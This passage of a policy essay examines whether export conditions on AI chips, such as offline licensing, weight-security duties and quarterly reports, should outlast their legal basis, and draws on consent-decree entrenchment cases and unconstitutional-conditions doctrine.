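The same researchers describe "offline licensing", in which a provider issues a signed code that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work. These licences are unrelated to export licences. The chip rejects codes that are forged, already used or meant for another chip, and it slows down or stops when its allowance runs out. At 40% use, an H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in a quarter. A provider could issue codes for that amount and withhold the next one until the operator had filed its quarterly report.

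Under offline licensing, chips stop running if officials do nothing, whereas an ordinary condition fades and the chips keep running. But the condition still depends on whoever holds the signing key, who could quickly issue an unlimited code. O'Gara and colleagues assume that national regulation or company policy authorises the scheme, and leave open who should issue the codes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives renewal to a "trusted authority" that could refuse it in dangerous circumstances, and also assumes that the authority keeps its mandate.

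The proposals that divide control among several governments come closest to dealing with a lost hook. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an agreement among the states that make advanced chips, with hardware that could give each party something like a veto. If every government had to approve a renewal, one withdrawal would stop the chips, but if a majority were enough, the others could keep them running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of such shared control and lists what to do when a party fails to respond as an unsolved problem.

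A fixed limit needs no renewal. Manufacturers could build chips that communicate quickly only within an approved group, and this limit would keep working after every law behind it had gone. It would also be hard to correct. Broken chips need replacing, so the group must have a secure way to admit new members. Developers are also learning to train over slow connections, which could weaken the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

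That paper also cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips have them. That is five and a half to eight years in total, so the programme would have to survive at least one presidential election. Firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, would be quicker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that firmware updates could add location checks and licensing without redesigning the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes firmware licences on current chips as very unlikely to withstand tampering by a government, though cameras might reveal it. A later update could also remove these controls.

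The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering and may include in the annual defence bill, is a modest version of such a condition. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require safeguards on exported AI chips. An industry association called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

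The bill might not add anything to the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic audits would also satisfy the March version, and that an operator who knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the text it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring one. Either way, a smuggled chip would report its location or fail to respond, and an official would have to act.

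An earlier text, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), tied two duties to different triggers. It required location checks on every covered chip before export, but only people who had received a licence or other authorisation had to notify the government. If BIS had stopped requiring licences, the location checks would have remained, but few new exporters would have had to give notice.

### Rewriting the data centre's three duties

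Suppose the hypothetical operator wants to ship its 20,000 H100s to the United Arab Emirates, where it needs a licence. Besides the licence, it signs a five-year agreement with Commerce, the chip supplier and the AI developers that will keep weights at the site. It also deposits $40 million with a bank. The agreement contains three terms:

- The operator must meet the attached security standard for guarding weights, whether or not the chips still need a licence. Each developer can sue over a breach and must consent to any change.
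- It must check who owns every customer renting more than 500 chips, and may sell the machines only to a buyer that accepts the whole agreement. The supplier can refuse repairs and updates to anyone who has not signed.
- It must send its quarterly report to Commerce and to an independent auditor. For each report the auditor does not receive within 30 days, the bank pays the US Treasury $2 million.

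There are 20 quarters in five years, so an operator that never reported would lose the whole deposit, which is far more than the $10,000 fine under the Defense Production Act.

| Event | Guarding weights | Screening customers | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS repeals the licence requirement | Continues under the agreement | Continues under the agreement | Continues under the agreement |
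| The statute behind the licence expires | Continues under the agreement | Continues under the agreement | Continues under the agreement |
| Commerce stops enforcing | Developers can still sue | The supplier can withhold support, but risks losing a customer | The bank still pays $2 million for each missed report |
| The sale falls through | Never begins | Never begins | Never begins |
| Commerce and the operator agree to end it | Continues unless every developer consents | Probably ends, unless the supplier objects | Ends, and the operator recovers its deposit |

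If a court found that Commerce had no authority to sign the agreement, the operator's promises to the developers and the supplier might survive as private contracts, but its duty to report to Commerce probably would not. If the operator broke the agreement by selling to a firm that had not signed it, the supplier could cut off repairs, but nobody could sue the new owner for the reports.

The weights are the best protected because the developers have their own reasons to sue. Only the government wanted the report, so once it loses interest, the reporting requirement can last only if the agreement gives another body both a right to the report and a reason to insist on it. A state attorney general might qualify at an American site, but has little connection to a site in Abu Dhabi.

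### The case against making conditions last

Durable terms can preserve a mistake. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose the five-year agreement had applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even at the slowest rate, by the end of its term a developer could match such a model with:

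10^26 ÷ 3^5 = about 4 × 10^23 operations

The operator's chips could do that in about 14 hours, compared with 145 days for the original threshold, and the agreement would not cover it. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a developer can sometimes train with a hundredth of the computing and make up the difference by running the finished model longer on each question. Experts also disagree about where to set the initial threshold. The proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban all training above ceilings that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

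The democratic objection to making conditions outlast their legal basis is older than AI. "Lawmakers always have dreamed of making their decisions irrevocable," wrote McConnell (1987) in *Why Hold Elections?*, an article on the use of consent decrees to protect policies from political change. If officials can put their programme into a court order before they leave, voters who elect someone else may still get the same programme. Detlefsen (1995), in *Government Consent Decrees and the Paradox of "Consent"*, warns that an interest group and an agency sympathetic to it can bypass the legislature and settle on terms that go well beyond what a court would have ordered.

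Such terms can last for decades. In *Shakman v. Pritzker* (2022, reproduced on FindLaw), a federal appeals court released the governor of Illinois from a 1972 decree against political hiring. He had complied with its aims for years. Contracts can also last for decades. In 2008 Chicago leased 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years in return for $1.16 billion, which the officials who signed could spend at once. Serkin notes in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* that later city governments may find it too expensive to change parking policy.

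In 1986 Attorney General Edwin Meese restricted settlements that limit a later administration's choices, but the Justice Department's *Authority of the United States to Enter Settlements Limiting the Future Exercise* (1999) concluded that most of his concerns were matters of policy, not law. The attorney general may generally agree in a settlement to limit discretion that a statute gives the executive, if that statute and others allow it, but not powers that come directly from the Constitution, such as the pardon. Commerce could therefore probably bind later administrations on some licensing decisions by settling a lawsuit, but its position is weaker outside litigation.

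A government can also use a deal to obtain what the legislature refused to require. *Regulation by Deal* (2009), by the law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, describes how the government used negotiated transactions in the 2008 financial crisis to work around limits on its authority. The insurer AIG gave up almost 80% of its equity in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing. An appeals court later held that the claim belonged to AIG, which had accepted the deal. A company that agrees to conditions in return for a chip licence is in a similar position, because it is also the party best able to challenge them.

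The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from using a benefit it could withhold to make people give up a constitutional right. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a family rebuild a beach house only if the public could cross their beach. The Supreme Court held that such a condition must serve the same purpose as the permit requirement. Later cases added that the condition must be roughly proportionate and extended the test to demands for money. In 2013 the Court also stopped the government from requiring groups that received HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

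A requirement to guard model weights on licensed chips would easily pass a test like *Nollan*'s because it serves the licence's security purpose, but the 15% payment on H20 sales would not. It is uncertain whether courts would apply the land cases to exports, but the test is a sensible guide for drafters either way. The less a term has to do with the reason for the licence, the weaker the case for making it permanent.

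### The reply, and sunset with review

Businesses and foreign governments often agree to terms only if they expect the terms to last. Serkin gives the example of a company that will clean up a spill or build a prison in return for favourable treatment later. The UAE has less reason to keep up its promised investment if the next president can stop chip deliveries at no cost. Under American law, the government generally cannot promise never to change a regulation, but it can promise to compensate the other party if it does.

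The risks also outlast administrations. Model weights stolen during one presidency are still in the thief's hands during the next. This is a stronger argument for guarding weights than for reporting on customers, because the government can restart a reporting programme but cannot recover a copied file.

Politicians often try to make their policies last. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that courts object to statutes that nobody can repeal, but accept programmes that survive because they create their own supporters, as Social Security did. Security duties could also create supporters, because a data centre operator that has paid for guards and audits has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

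The democratic objection is strongest when a later government has decided against a policy but cannot end it. It is much weaker when a duty would otherwise lapse because Congress missed a deadline or BIS changed a rule for some other reason. The five-year agreement covers both cases, and a government worried about binding its successors could drop the developers' veto and keep the rest. Commerce could then end the duties, but it would have to decide to do so.

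Regular review can deal with outdated terms. The Federal Consent Decree Fairness Act, a 2005 bill, would have let state and local officials seek release from a decree after four years or a change of elected government. Greve (2005), who supported the bill, told the Senate that the other side would have to prove the decree was still necessary. Congress did not pass it. The foreign investment statute takes a milder approach, requiring the committee to review its agreements periodically and end or amend those that a threat no longer justifies.

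The important choice is what happens if nobody carries out the review. Under the Defense Production Act, the duty ends if nobody acts. The operator's agreement could instead require Commerce to publish a review every two years, let it raise or lower any computing threshold within stated limits, and keep the duties in force until the review is published. If Commerce neglected the review, the operator could be left with outdated obligations, but for no longer than the five years it signed for.
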